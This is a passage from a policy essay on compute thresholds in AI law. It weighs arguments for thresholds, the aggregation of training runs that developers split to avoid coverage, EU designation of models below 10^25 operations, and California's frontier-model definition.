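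Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends thresholds as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. It argues that regulators cannot run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every model, and that requiring every developer to run them would hurt startups most. Alternatives such as the number of users, it notes, can be measured only after release. For models that reason at length, it suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or covering any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold. It calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge".

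Transformer also argues that secret training is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government. This is a good response to concerns about hidden runs, but it doesn't address runs that a company divides openly, reporting every part accurately and relying on the wording of the law.

Events since then support parts of both positions. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 weakens Transformer's claim that the most advanced models are consistently trained with the most compute. The June 2026 White House order relies on classified tests instead of a count of training operations. But California, New York and Illinois have adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act would too. Ball's own later work with Ramakrishnan includes a version in which one model above 10^26 brings a whole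 company under the rules.

Aggregation answers only the criticism that the law fails to count compute a developer has used, as with A, B and C. It doesn't help with models that really took less compute. Running totals and a floor are worth writing because they add little burden and developers mostly have the records. Special multipliers for expansion, distillation or inference are harder to justify, since each relies on an estimate of compute savings that may be out of date before the law takes effect.

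### Designation below the threshold

Models that used less compute need a different safeguard. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It has had this power since August 2025.

European environmental law shows why a purely numerical threshold can be inadequate. In CJEU (2013), a case about extending Salzburg's airport, the Court of Justice criticized an Austrian threshold that considered only a project's size and not, for example, how many people lived nearby, according to Agence Europe's *Austrian environmental assessment threshold is set too high*. Ten years later, the court ruled that governments using thresholds must also consider location, for example by setting different thresholds for different places, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules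 on criteria that determine requirement to assess* reports. An AI rule could similarly set a lower threshold for models trained on sensitive material, as Executive Order 14110 did for biological sequence data.

Designation may come too late to remedy splitting. According to the European Commission, if a provider passed 10^25 and failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider. If the model was below the threshold and the Commission designates it for its capabilities, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A company that divides its work in a way the count misses therefore has no duties until someone notices the model, which may be after its release.

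A designated provider must also wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. These limits protect the decision from constant challenge, but a small developer could spend half a year under duties written for the largest companies.

California defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, with no equivalent power to designate models below the threshold. Its Department of Technology can recommend a new definition once a year, but a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would stay outside the definition until the legislature acted. A drafter who adds a power of designation should also give the regulator a way to learn about such models, for example through the short lineage record for modified models, because a regulator that receives filings only from developers above the threshold is unlikely to find them.
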